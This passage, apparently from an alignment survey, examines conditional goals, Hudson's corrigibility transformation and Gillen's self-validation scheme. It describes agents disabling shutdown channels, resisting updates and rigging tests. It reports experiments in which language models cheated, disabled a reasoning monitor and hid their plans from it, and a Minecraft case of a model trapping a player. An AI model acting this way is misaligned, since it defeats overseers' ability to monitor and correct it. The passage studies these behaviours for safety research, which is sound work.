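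More thinking doesn't correct the error, and a little uncertainty often doesn't either. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It can calculate the value of going right, but only for the case where it is malfunctioning, so it goes left again. A designer can instead make the agent try every action occasionally. If similar situations come up often enough, the agent can then learn what each action leads to. But this is not a safe way to learn about actions such as deleting files or destroying a shutdown button.

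A conditional objective can have the same fault. An agent that is certain it won't ask its operator may conclude that asking would lead to disaster, and then never ask. Designers can reduce the risk by giving the world model each possible action as an input and leaving out any belief about which action the agent will choose. Taylor's "do" assumes a model of this kind, and Spohn and Levi's argument supports leaving out the belief.

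Treating an agent's choice as a separate input works best when the agent is clearly separate from its environment, like someone playing a video game. Demski and Garrabrant study agents that are part of the world they model. That world may contain copies of the agent or others who can predict it. What they do then depends on what they expect the agent to choose, so the agent cannot treat its choice as a separate input.

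### When others react to the agent's expected conduct

Some goals apply only if another party acts, and that party decides whether to act by predicting what the agent will do. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a goal of this kind. Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays him. To protect herself, she adopts an additional, meaningless goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If she cares about this enough, Bob can threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay him, but if he carries out his threat, he makes a harmless sphere instead of killing her.

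Baumann prefers a dormant version, in which Alice cares about the sphere only if somebody creates it because of a threat. The new goal then doesn't interfere with anything else she does. But Alice needs a reliable way to recognise threats, and Baumann thinks it is quite hard to tell them apart from offers of mutually beneficial trade. If she mistook a supplier's "pay or we stop delivering" for a threat, the wrong goal would apply.

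Whether Bob threatens to make the sphere depends on what he expects Alice to do later. Suppose he demands 20. By her original goals, Alice should refuse to pay anything to stop him making a sphere. If Bob expects her to reason this way when the time comes, he will threaten her life instead. The plan "pay if somebody threatens to make the sphere" as a whole serves her original goals by drawing threats away from her life, but actually paying does not. Procrastinate has a similar problem, because the best sequence of actions includes a step that she won't want to take later.

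Alice therefore has to convince Bob that the goal is real. This is hard because once she has the goal, she has a reason to keep it secret. Telling people about the sphere invites threats to make one. Baumann notes that she could announce the change more easily before making it. AI systems might avoid the problem if others could inspect or simulate them, or if their designers built in the goal from the start.

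The size of the reaction matters too. If making spheres is easier or less risky than murder, Alice will receive more threats and lose more money. If she instead becomes harder to threaten, Bob may punish her for the change to discourage others, and he would target her life because she doesn't yet care about spheres. Baumann therefore wants the surrogate goal to leave threats exactly as attractive as before. But the difficulty of carrying out each threat changes with technology and with who makes it, so the designer would have to keep the surrogate matched to the original goal.

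Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the new goal would be unstable, because once Alice cares about the sphere, she has a reason to protect it with another surrogate goal, or to delete the goal so that nobody can exploit it. In a comment on Baumann's post, he suggested choosing an event that would sometimes happen naturally and is easy to prevent, so that the agent would have a reason to keep caring about it even without threats. But a goal to prevent natural events would also affect what the agent does when nobody is making threats.

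Baumann replies that Alice could also value keeping her new goals, though he is unsure how to implement this without blocking useful changes. He sees less difficulty for an agent that follows updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses the policy that is best across all the situations it might face, then follows it in each one. If the best policy under its original goals is to take threats about spheres seriously, the agent does so without changing its goals. It still has to identify threats correctly, and Bob still has to believe that it will follow the policy when he makes a threat.

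## Scoring actions as if a later choice were already made

When an agent's goal depends on what it will choose later, the agent may have no consistent plan. A designer can avoid this by scoring actions as if a particular later choice were already made, while letting the agent choose differently in practice. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) does this for an agent whose operators may want to change its goal. The condition C is "no update arrives", the main goal G is the agent's present goal, and the fallback D is whatever the update contains, which may be an order to shut down.

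The agent is free to reject any update. It scores each action by its present goal as if it were going to reject the update, picks the highest-scoring one, and then accepts the update anyway.

### How the transformation works

Hudson sets out the method for a Markov decision process, in which action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ with a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that doesn't depend on how the agent reached $s$. Each step earns a reward $R(s, a, s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent's goal consists of the reward function and the discount factor. Hudson includes the goal in the state, so updating the goal changes the state.

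The long-term value of an action under goal G, if the agent follows policy π afterwards, is

$$Q_G^{\pi}(s,a) = E\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_G^{\pi}(s')\bigr],$$

where $V_G^{\pi}(s')$ is the discounted total of the rewards it expects from $s'$ onwards. The transformation then has four steps:

1. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to reject or accept any update that arrives during it. Call the two versions of an action $a_0$ (reject) and $a_1$ (accept).
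2. The designer makes the predicted long-term value of an action its immediate reward, and sets the discount factor to 0. The agent now looks only one step ahead, but it still behaves as before, because that one reward already includes the long-term benefits of blocking updates.
3. Both versions of an action get the value of the version that rejects, so the agent is indifferent between them.
4. The accepting version gets a small bonus δ, whether or not an update arrives.

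The resulting reward is

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G^{\pi}(s, a_0) + \delta\, I_{i=1},$$

where $I_{i=1}$ is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it rejects, and π is the best policy under the original goal. The score therefore supposes that the agent will also reject later updates whenever that serves the original goal.

Suppose an update is certain to arrive. Ordinary work is worth 10 if the agent rejects the update and 3 if it accepts. Blocking the update channel and then working is worth 9 either way. The bonus in this table is 0.5.

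| Action | Value under the original goal | Score under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work and reject | **10** | 10 |
| Work and accept | 3 | **10.5** |
| Block, work and reject | 9 | 9 |
| Block, work and accept | 9 | 9.5 |

Without the free option, an agent with the original goal can choose only between the two rows where it accepts the update, so it blocks the channel. With the option, it works and rejects the update. The transformed agent works and accepts the update, and the update goes through.

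Any positive bonus makes accepting better than rejecting without changing how working compares with blocking, so nobody has to calculate the right amount. The agent gets the bonus even if no update arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

The score resembles the compensation in indifference methods, but unlike the 2015 formula of Soares and colleagues, it doesn't reward managing the news. In their coin example, Hudson's agent values the coin at 5 with or without the mechanical arm, because rejecting a press doesn't turn tails into heads. Hudson makes a related objection to Thornley's neutral agents, whose choices may depend heavily on what they expect in very unlikely cases.

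### What the proofs cover

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same in a world where updates through designated channels left its goal unchanged. This must hold for every state, and for every set of states in which updates might lose their effect. This means the agent never acts in order to avoid a legitimate update.

The main theorem applies to any "basic" goal, meaning one that doesn't value keeping the goal for its own sake. The proof that the transformed goal is corrigible is short. The agent looks one step ahead and scores every action as if it rejected updates. The score doesn't depend on what an accepted update would do, so changing what it would do can't change which actions are best.

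A second part of the theorem is that, until the first update signal, the transformed agent serves the original goal as well as an agent with that goal would. This assumes that an agent's goal affects the world only through the agent's actions, except that it may also affect the chance that the goal persists. Hudson, however, expects that people would cooperate more readily with a corrigible agent.

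The later version, a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds two results. According to the abstract of *Corrigibility Transformation*, the new goals perform as well as any corrigible goals can and give the agent a reason to let people override it in the middle of an action.

Hudson sees another weakness in the 2015 formula, which is that an agent might manipulate its own beliefs to expect more. Here the trainer can prevent this by giving the reward after the agent selects an action but before it carries the action out, so the score is settled before the action can alter the agent's beliefs or goal.

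The definition still permits some unwelcome behaviour. If blocking the channel also freed some computing power, so that blocking was worth 10.5 instead of 9, the transformed agent would block. It would still count as corrigible, because it would also block if updates had no effect. This is the same worry about small savings that Carey raised. Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that the method doesn't discourage an agent from preventing updates when it loses no value by doing so, and advises designers to make sure the agent would lose value by disrupting the channels.

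Like the agents in Armstrong's and Holtman's work on indifference, the transformed agent does not prepare for an update. It will start a long job that an update is certain to interrupt, because it scores the job as if it will reject the update and finish.

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt have proposed that an agent should also keep people well enough informed to request a shutdown when they should, and that shutting it down should cause no harm. Hudson replies that designers can put these requirements into the original goal. However, a penalty for harm caused *by a shutdown* would have no effect, because the agent scores its actions as if it had rejected the shutdown. The penalty has to apply whenever the agent is not ready to stop safely, even if nobody stops it.

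### When rejection is costly, unreliable or temporary

In the example, working is worth only 1 more than blocking, so the transformed agent goes back to blocking if rejecting an update lowers the value of its work by more than 1. It also goes back to blocking if rejection doesn't lower the value of its work but fails too often. If rejection fails with probability $f$, ordinary work is worth $10 - 7f$, which is less than 9 when $f$ is greater than $1/7$.

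A designer could have the agent suppose that its rejection also succeeds. But this makes the score a conditional value again, so it is safe only if failures are very rare or are unrelated to how well the work goes.

The option to reject updates also has to last. If the operators will remove it tomorrow and then send the update, rejecting updates today achieves nothing. Ordinary work is then worth 3 and blocking the channel is worth 9, so the agent blocks it while it can. The agent would also give up as much as 1 to stop the operators from removing the option.

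For the same reason, operators can't easily keep a second switch that the agent has no power to refuse. If the agent thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that they will use it, it has a reason to disable that switch. So the operators have to give the agent a real veto, possibly before they know whether training has given it the transformed goal. If training hasn't, the agent can avoid shutdown just by using the veto, without tampering with anything. This seems to be the method's most serious practical drawback.

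An update may also bring new abilities that could make accepting it better for the original goal. For such cases, Hudson suggests scoring each action by the value of accepting the update or the value of rejecting it, whichever is higher. But if accepting is worth 12 and rejecting is worth 10, an agent using this score would give up as much as 2 to get people to send the update. The proof of corrigibility uses only the value of rejecting, so it doesn't cover this version.

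### Looking only one step ahead

The transformed agent can plan far ahead, because the predictions that make up its score include long-term consequences. But it must give no weight to its *future scores*. Suppose it can earn 10.5 again at the next step if it keeps its goal, and it counts no scores earned after an update. If it gives that next score a weight of only 0.05, rejecting the update is worth 10 + 0.525 = 10.525, slightly more than the 10.5 for accepting. With a bonus of 10 instead of 0.5, it would still accept up to a weight of one half, so a large bonus offers some protection against imperfect training.

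The method also assumes that the agent judges each choice by its effects, as in causal decision theory. In an online discussion of the proposal, a commenter objected that reinforcement learning adjusts a whole policy that the agent applies at every step, and that language models can already reason by other decision theories. An agent that treated its choices at all steps as one decision might prefer a policy that raises its score at each later step. It could then act as if it cared about the long run, even though its objective at each step is only that step's score.

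The reply was that training should select against such reasoning by default, and that developers could also train against it directly, though perhaps not robustly. Default selection works only where the two ways of reasoning lead to different behaviour during training, so it would miss an agent whose reasoning differs only in situations it first meets after deployment.

The same commenter argued that trained systems don't necessarily pursue their reward at all. In that case, they also have less reason to protect a goal. Hudson argues that training would still help, because it reinforces accepting updates with every action and never reinforces giving something up to avoid them.

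### Predicting what follows a rejection

In most realistic settings, nobody can write down the long-term value of every action, so Hudson has a neural network estimate it. One part of the network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts their value. The algorithm works as follows:

- At each step, the actor chooses an action together with whether to accept updates, and the program stores what happened.
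- If the chosen action accepts updates, the program trains the network on everything it has stored. It samples several actions for each stored step, takes the critic's value for rejecting updates in each case, and adds δ to the actions that accept. The actor then becomes more likely to choose the actions that score above average.
- The program also corrects the critic, using the reward that followed each action and the critic's prediction for the next state.
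- If the chosen action rejects updates, the program only stores the step and waits. Training is itself an update, so the agent can refuse it.

The accepting and rejecting versions of an action share one estimate, so the critic's errors don't weaken the preference for accepting. But they can change whether working scores higher than blocking. If the agent accepts every update, the critic gets no data on what follows a rejection. If it wrongly predicted 3 for working and rejecting, the agent would block the channel.

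Some evidence comes from ordinary steps, because accepting and rejecting lead to the same results when no update arrives. For the remaining cases, Hudson suggests keeping a small probability of real rejection, which also avoids conditioning on an action that has zero probability. If that probability were 1% each time, the agent would reject two requests in a row only once in 10,000 cases. That is acceptable for routine corrections but less acceptable for an emergency stop.

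Training may also reward a critic for misleading the agent. If the trainer can check only the prediction for the action the agent takes, the critic may score better by giving wrong predictions for the other actions, so that the agent takes an action whose result is easier to predict. Hudson proposes training two critics in a zero-sum competition, which keeps their incentive to be accurate but removes their incentive to influence which action the agent takes.

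A more basic problem raised in the online discussion is that the system needs long training before it behaves corrigibly, and this training may be safe only in a simulation. The reply was that a pretrained model with a good world model would need less training, and that any method for training powerful agents faces the same difficulty.

### Successors and helpers

A transformed agent might still build a helper that doesn't accept updates, because such a helper may be easier to make and nobody can divert it from its task. Hudson's extended version therefore lets an agent reject updates to every agent it creates, directly or indirectly. An update to any of them needs the approval of that agent and all its predecessors. Each agent scores its actions as if it rejected all these updates, so it gains nothing from making a helper that resists them.

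To address the remaining difference in cost, Hudson adds a penalty for creating agents that lack the arrangement, larger than anything the agent could gain by creating one. The theorem then extends to successors, but only if the designer has a complete list of the actions that create such agents. If a script that runs overnight isn't on the list, the agent can use it without a penalty. Hudson notes that the more useful the strategy the penalty rules out, the stronger the agent's incentive to find a loophole in the list.

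Requiring unanimous approval also makes small chances of rejection add up. If each of 20 agents in a line of succession independently rejected 1% of updates so that its critic could learn, an update to the last agent would fail about 18% of the time.

### Experiments in small grids

Hudson's first experiment tests whether an agent accepts shutdown. To reach a goal worth 32 points, the agent must cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. Only one tile is a designated channel. The agent can press a button to disable either tile, but it can reject shutdown only at the designated one. It should disable the other tile and accept shutdown at the designated one.

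Hudson compared the transformation with four other ways of training, in 64 runs each. These are the results for the designated tile when both tiles were active at the start:

| Training | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| Extra 2 points for accepting shutdown | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| Extra 128 points for accepting shutdown | 9.4% | 10.9% |
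| No option to reject | 0.0% | 62.5% |
| Corrigibility transformation | **89.1%** | **3.1%** |

When the chance of a signal was 90%, the transformed agents accepted nearly every shutdown. When the designated tile was off from the start, they reached the goal in every run. The fourth row supports the theory well because agents that couldn't refuse a shutdown usually disabled the tile.

The third row shows that the comparison also depends on how fast the agents learned. An agent that gets 128 points for accepting shutdown and 32 for the goal should accept, but these agents rarely did. All the agents first practised paths on which they rejected shutdown, then trained for 1,024 more rounds. The transformation adds its bonus of 8 at every accepting step, so it gives the agent many more chances to learn to accept than a reward that comes only with actual shutdown.

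In the second experiment, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking a *supervised* unripe fruit had a 90% chance of triggering an update, after which the agent would avoid unripe fruit. Over 32 training runs and three densities of fruit, the transformed agents accepted 95% to 98% of updates, compared with about 5% for ordinary agents. A large reward for accepting did nearly as well where fruit was plentiful, at 96%, but fell to 74% where it was scarce. Agents that couldn't reject updates mostly avoided supervised fruit.

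The transformed agents may not have been fully indifferent to supervision, though. Where fruit was plentiful, ordinary agents picked almost equal numbers of supervised and unsupervised unripe fruit, but the transformed agents picked an average of 1.09 supervised and 0.43 unsupervised ones before their update. The gap was much smaller where fruit was scarce, at 1.06 to 0.81. The reward formula gives the transformed agents no reason to seek updates, so the imbalance probably comes from how they learned.

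### A test with language models

In the later version of the paper, Hudson also tests the idea as a written instruction. Hudson gave three language models 64 programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task description, so a model can pass them only by cheating. The prompt contained an instruction to cheat and a warning that another language model would monitor the models' reasoning and stop the code if it detected cheating.

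The first prompt gave the model no way to disable the monitor, and the second let the model disable it with a simple command. The third offered the same command but told the model to "act as though you will disable the monitor" without actually disabling it. "Hid its reasoning" in the table is the monitor model's estimate of how often a cheating model tried to disguise its plan.

| Model and behaviour | No command | Command offered | Transformation prompt |
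|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 disabled the monitor | – | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B disabled the monitor | – | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5-Turbo disabled the monitor | – | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 hid its reasoning | 42.3% | 46.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B hid its reasoning | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5-Turbo hid its reasoning | 3.6% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The models still cheated on 86% to 97% of tasks under the third prompt, and the monitor caught almost all of the cheating. An operator would want a corrigible agent with a bad goal to behave this way, because the agent pursues the goal openly and leaves the monitor able to stop it.

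The fall in disabling is weak evidence for the transformation, because the prompt included an instruction not to disable the monitor. The change in Kimi-K2.5's reasoning is more interesting. Offering the command didn't reduce hiding at all, even though in theory a model that can switch off its monitor without penalty has no need to hide anything. Hiding almost disappeared only when the prompt instructed the model to think as though the monitor would be off. A fourth prompt that offered the command and prohibited its use, without the "as though" wording, would have shown how much that wording contributes beyond the prohibition.

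## A goal that applies only if it was specified correctly

A condition can also concern the goal itself. Designers rarely write down exactly what they want, and an agent that searches hard enough may find a plan that meets the written goal in a way nobody wanted. Researchers call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. A comment under Jeremy Gillen's post *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025) gives an example from the video game Minecraft. Anthropic's model Claude was told to protect a player. Whenever monsters were near, it teleported to the player and built walls around them, which kept the player safe but unable to move.

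Gillen proposes an agent that looks for such faults in its own goal. Its objective is "pursue g if g is correctly specified, otherwise shut down", where g is the goal as the designer wrote it.

### Checks kept back from the planner

The idea comes from the way engineers test machine-learning models. A model can score well on its training data by learning quirks that don't hold elsewhere, which is called overfitting. Engineers therefore hold back some of the data, called the validation set, and test the trained model on it. A good score there is strong evidence that the model has learned something general, because training did not optimize for that score.

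A goal like "bring me some coffee" doesn't come in thousands of pieces that a designer could divide this way. Gillen therefore starts by describing the goal in several ways, listing properties of the outcome, properties of plans that should lead to it, and consequences that should follow from it. The designer gives some of these descriptions to the planner and holds back the rest.

In the coffee example, the planner is told only that the user should have hot coffee on the desk in five minutes. The held-back checks include these:

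- The building's use of energy, water and gas stays within normal bounds.
- Nobody hears a loud noise in the house in the next five minutes.
- The number of people in the house stays the same, and so does the number likely to visit over the next week.
- People nearby spend about as much money as usual.
- The agent uses the kettle in the kitchen and the coffee grounds in the cupboard.

A plan to order from a hundred cafés at once, so that at least one delivery arrives in time, would achieve the goal but fail the checks on money and visitors.

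Gillen also works through a harder task, which is to copy a strawberry accurately down to its cells but not its molecules.

| | Given to the planner | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What the copy looks like, its approximate chemistry in every 0.01 mm³, and no change outside the room | The number, types and positions of its cells |
| Plan | The effort involved and how normal the plan is | No tiny machines that can copy themselves |
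| Consequences | The results of comparing the two strawberries, for example under an electron microscope | No effect on outside quantities such as world population, or biomass within 100 km after 5,000 days |

A pass is stronger evidence that a goal is correct when fewer faulty goals would also pass. Suppose half of all goals are faulty, every correct goal passes, and one in five faulty goals also passes. A pass then raises the probability that the goal is correct from 0.5 to about 0.83.

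The checks stop providing evidence if the planner knows about them. A capable planner would look for a plan that gets past them, just as a student who has seen the exam questions can pass without knowing the subject. Gillen proposes to address this by making the agent itself want to know the result.

### How the agent tests its own goal

This requires a fact-conditional goal, a goal that depends on something the agent's world model treats as a fact the agent can discover but not change. Gillen's example is an agent that wants diamonds if all swans are white and knowledge otherwise. Such a goal is odd, but it fits ordinary expected-utility theory as long as the description of each outcome includes the fact. It is a form of branching utility in which the agent can't influence the condition.

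The procedure has five parts:

- The world model *WM* takes a plan and a goal and predicts whether the plan would achieve the goal.
- The optimiser *O* takes a world model and a goal and returns a plan for achieving the goal.
- The validation goal *q* contains the held-back checks.
- The hidden fact *h* is a variable in the world model that stands for "g is correctly specified".
- The overall goal *u* is "g if h, otherwise shut down".

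The agent can't observe h directly. Its world model links h to a single kind of evidence, namely what would happen if the optimiser planned for g alone. If that plan would also satisfy q, this counts as evidence for h, and if not, as evidence against it. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It runs O(WM, u) and starts to carry out the resulting plan.
2. Because the right action depends on h, the plan begins with a test. The agent works out O(WM, g), the plan it would have made for g alone, and uses its world model to predict whether that plan satisfies q. In symbols, it computes WM(O(WM, g), q).
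3. If the hypothetical plan passes, the agent pursues g. Otherwise it shuts down.

So the condition concerns only what the agent would do in a hypothetical case. Instructions such as "if you will use the network, save bandwidth" are circular because the condition depends on the plan the agent actually adopts. But the hypothetical plan depends on g, not on which branch applies, so the agent can work it out before deciding what to do.

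The procedure allows the agent to test one plan and carry out another. If g permits several plans, the agent may test one that uses the kettle and then carry out one that orders from a hundred cafés. A designer could prevent this by having the agent carry out exactly the plan that passed the test.

### Why the agent would not rig the test

Suppose h has probability 0.5. Pursuing g when h is true and shutting down when h is false are each worth 10, and the wrong action is worth 0. If the agent tests h honestly, it learns which action is right and gets 10. If it rigs or skips the test, it learns nothing, so it has to guess and gets 5 on average.

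Now suppose the designer writes the condition as "the test passes" and values shutdown after a failure at 4. An honest test has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Rigging the test to pass gives 10, because this wording counts a rigged pass the same as a real one.

The lower value of shutdown doesn't cause the reversal. If shutdown is worth 4 but the condition is still the fact h, rigging the test remains a mistake.

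| Condition | Value of a right shutdown | Honest test | Test rigged to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact h | 10 | **10** | 5 |
| The fact h | 4 | **7** | 5 |
| "The test passes" | 4 | 7 | **10** |

In general, let $p$ be the probability of h, $a$ the value of pursuing g when h is true, and $b$ the value of shutting down when h is false. The agent's gain from an honest test is

$$\min\{pa,\ (1-p)b\}.$$

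This has the same form as the robot's gain from waiting in the off-switch game. It is never negative, but it can be very small. If the agent is already 99% sure that its goal is correct, and $a$ is 10 and $b$ is 4, the test is worth only 0.04, and the agent will skip it if the computing time is worth more than that. Gillen wants the test to be the only evidence that can change the agent's belief in h, which would also keep the agent from becoming confident without testing. The designer would still have to choose a starting probability that isn't too high.

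The proposal therefore depends on whether the world model treats h as a fact. Gillen notes that world models already contain many facts of this kind, such as facts about the past, but concedes that it could be very difficult to specify one in the world model of an advanced AI. Ordinary behaviour may not reveal a mistake, because an agent that has never had a chance to rig its test acts the same way whether its condition is h or "the test passes".

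The definition also has to make h something the agent can't change. An agent can't change what a given optimiser returns for a given goal and world model, just as it can't change whether a number is prime. But Gillen's definition refers to what the optimiser would return if it ran *right now*, and the agent may be able to rewrite its optimiser or choose what its world model learns beforehand. Defining h with fixed copies of the optimiser, world model, g and q from the start would remove that influence and make learning about h uninfluenceable.

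Gillen also hopes to extend the scheme to agents that discover only halfway through a job that some of the checks fail, but fixed copies make this harder. For example, the agent might find the kettle broken and need a different plan. A world model copied at the start still represents the kettle as working, so it can't be used to test the new plan. If the test uses the agent's latest knowledge instead, the agent can influence the result by choosing what to look at.

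### Does the agent need false beliefs?

Thornley, whose theorems concern agents that do rank working and shutting down relative to each other, raised two objections in the comments. He first asked how an agent could believe that it cannot influence whether its plan passes validation. A capable agent's other beliefs would imply that it can. So the agent must hold inconsistent beliefs, conclude that it can influence the result, or believe something false about how the world works.

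Gillen replied that all the agent's beliefs are true. It knows that it could tamper with the test, but the structure of its goal gives it no reason to. He compared the agent to a patient, who wouldn't falsify a medical test, since the result determines what to do next.

The reply is right about the agent that Gillen describes. "The test passes" and "g is correctly specified" are different statements, and the agent can know that it controls only the first. Similarly, someone can warm a thermometer without believing that this gives them a fever. The objection does apply to a system whose designer meant to install h but installed the test result, because that system would leave the test alone only if it were mistaken about its power to change the result.

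### Does the agent need incomplete preferences?

Thornley then raised an objection similar to his second theorem. A useful agent prefers some plan A+ to another plan A, given that both pass. If its preferences are complete, it therefore can't consider both plans exactly as good as shutdown. It might then try to make A+ pass because it prefers A+ to shutdown, or to make A fail because it prefers shutdown to A.

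John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* that if an agent with complete preferences spends resources to improve its results within each branch, it must sometimes spend them to move between branches too.

Gillen answered that Thornley had left h out of the outcomes. The agent in the second row of the table above ranks four kinds of outcome:

| | g correctly specified | g faulty |
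|---|---|---|
| Agent pursues g | 10 | 0 |
| Agent shuts down | 0 | 4 |

These preferences are complete and transitive, and the agent would much rather be in the left column, but tampering can't move it there. When g is faulty, rigging the test to pass only moves the agent up within the right column, from 4 to 0. Preferring A+ to shutdown therefore gives it no reason to rig the test.

Wentworth's result doesn't rule this agent out either, because the agent doesn't behave as his argument requires. It will spend resources to shut down if it learns that g is faulty, and to keep working if it learns that g is correct. In the second case, it may resist an operator who tries to stop it. A faulty goal that passes by mistake would therefore leave the operator with an agent that is misdirected and unwilling to stop. Gillen says that the scheme is a narrow remedy for Goodharting and doesn't try to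 make the agent corrigible, so the designer still needs a separate method for shutdown on request.

Thornley also doubted the medical comparison. A patient wants accurate results in order to get well. An AI would want accurate results about its goal only if it wanted what people really want, and nobody can assume that it does. Gillen replied that the goal u makes the information useful even if g is bad. This is correct for an agent that has u, but Thornley's doubt also applies to u. Developers who can't reliably give an agent the goal they intend may also fail to give it a goal with h in the right place.

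Thornley's alternative is an agent with no preference between any two outcomes that differ in whether the plan passes. This agent would never give anything up to influence the test, and the designer wouldn't need to define h.

But as with the neutral agents and the coin, this doesn't prevent tampering that uses no resources. Using the method Wentworth's post describes, the agent could make its weaker plans fail and its better ones pass, which would raise the average value of a passing plan without changing the overall pass rate. An agent with Gillen's goal would leave the results alone if it had the right h.

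### Making shutdown worth more

In case the agent can manipulate h after all, Gillen adds what he calls an escape valve by giving shutdown a higher value than pursuing g. An agent that can rig the test will then make it fail and shut down at once.

Suppose shutting down when the condition is false is worth 12, and pursuing g when it is true is still worth 10. If the condition is mistakenly specified as "the test passes", an honest test gives 11 on average, rigging a pass gives 10 and rigging a failure gives 12. The agent therefore rigs a failure and shuts down every time, so its designers soon notice that something is wrong. If h works as intended, an honest test gives 11 and an uninformed guess gives at most 6, so the agent still tests honestly. The safeguard therefore shouldn't interfere with a scheme that works.

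But the value of shutdown can't rise without limit, because no test is perfect. In the earlier example, the agent is about 83% sure that g is correct after the pass, so it will still shut down if a correct shutdown is worth more than 50.

An agent that prefers shutdown may also seek it in harmful ways. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* warns that such an agent might delay shutdown and first make large changes to the world so that its plan can't fail. The risk is greater in that paper's design, which makes shutdown hard to reach. Gillen's agent can shut down at any time, so it has much less to prepare. *Shutdown Safety Valves* also considers defining the goal as shutting down by pressing the button, so that neither pressing a button that does nothing nor shutting down another way would count.

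Goldstein and Robinson argue that agents that seek shutdown have the further advantage of acting as trip wires for dangerous capabilities. In Gillen's scheme, an unexpected shutdown would instead be a sign of a badly written goal or a badly defined h. The operator would have to investigate to find out which.

### A simulated planner that knows about the test

The scheme hides the checks only from the planner that the agent simulates when it works out O(WM, g). If that planner could tell that someone would check its plan, it would design the plan to pass so that it could achieve g, and passing would no longer be evidence of anything.

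Gillen's solution is to control what the simulated planner believes. During the simulation, the world model must represent the situation as it was when the agent started planning, and must imply that the agent will carry out the plan immediately. So the scheme does need a false belief, but the simulated planner holds it, not the agent. Gillen calls this a load-bearing assumption but considers it reasonable, because simulating other agents is common. For example, a game-playing program predicts its opponent's moves without modeling the opponent as aware of being simulated.

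The task is harder than the comparison with chess suggests. A chess program's model of its opponent contains little beyond the rules and the position. Here the planner needs nearly everything the agent knows, or its plan won't resemble what the agent would do with g. That knowledge could include the agent's own code, its designers' emails and published descriptions of the scheme. If the designer removes only the direct statement that a test will follow, a capable planner may infer the test from the remaining information. Removing more information makes the hypothetical plan less realistic.

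One commenter suggested specifying exactly how the imagined world differs from the real one. The agent would work out which output would achieve g in a world identical to the real one except that its counterpart there doesn't check plans. If that output passes the checks in the imagined world, the agent produces the same output in the real one. Gillen wasn't sure that this differed from his solution, but it does make the agent carry out the same plan it tested.

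The commenter also found a way for it to fail. Suppose the chosen plan edits the agent's source code by moving to a certain place in the file, deleting some characters and typing new ones. The real agent's file also contains the validation code, so the same keystrokes may damage that code or stop the program from running. A plan can therefore depend on the only difference between the two worlds even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat.

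### Revising a goal until it passes

When a goal fails validation, its designer will naturally change it and try again. Gillen warns that repeating this until the goal passes amounts to training on the validation set. If one faulty goal in five passes, a designer who tries five faulty versions has a 67% chance of seeing at least one pass, assuming the results are independent. With ten versions, the chance is 89%. The designer can therefore end up selecting a faulty goal that passes the checks, even though the planner has learned nothing about them.

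Gillen's later post, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), makes a broader argument against relying on repeated fixes. It compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The lake tests soon reveal leaks and other simple faults. After that, the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake, which they can't get from more lake tests. AI developers are in a worse position because, after training a system on examples of a fault, they often can't tell whether they have removed the cause or only taught the system to pass the test.

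According to the post, each fault found and fixed improves the odds, but these gains soon run out. The held-back checks have the same limitation, because each revision removes only the faults they can detect. A designer can reduce the problem by keeping several sets of checks in reserve and retiring each set once a goal has failed it.

The designer's reaction to a failure therefore matters as much as the test. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on the proposal, approves of splitting the descriptions into two groups as long as a shutdown leads to "some institutional response", such as firing whoever was responsible for the faulty goal. He compares this to Richard Feynman's account of the Space Shuttle's software, which an independent group tested as a customer would. The programmers treated any error found at that stage as very serious, even though no flight had been at risk.

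*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* reaches a similar conclusion about its own design. It sketches a proof that developers would never create a dangerous AI. The proof assumes that some less capable AI could already reach the shutdown button, that developers would test such an AI before building a dangerous one, that the less capable AI would press the button at once, and that developers would then stop building stronger systems. The last assumption depends on people, and developers who respond to each shutdown by making the button harder to reach would defeat the button's purpose. Similarly, a designer who responds to each failed validation by deleting the check that failed would defeat the purpose of validation.

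### Good plans that nobody expected

Byrnes also objected that the scheme would block good ideas. People want advanced AI to find solutions they wouldn't have thought of. They call an unexpected plan clever or Goodharting depending on whether they like the result, but Byrnes sees no structural difference between the two, so a system that reliably blocks Goodharting will also block clever plans. He added that this loss might be acceptable in some circumstances.

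Gillen replied that a Goodharting plan, unlike a clever one, exploits a gap between the written goal and what the designer wants. If the held-back checks list only things the designer wants, a clever plan will pass them. Byrnes then separated two reasons for adding a check. A designer may include something because they want it, in which case the check is just a careful restatement of the goal. Or they may include it because they expect any solution to look that way, which excludes unexpected solutions. Byrnes thought Gillen's proposal mostly involved checks of the first sort, with some of the second. Gillen agreed that he may have included too many expectations.

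The coffee list contains both. Most people want their coffee made without loud noises, but few care whether the agent uses the kettle in the kitchen. An agent that accepted a fresh cup from a colleague would fail the kettle check for no good reason.

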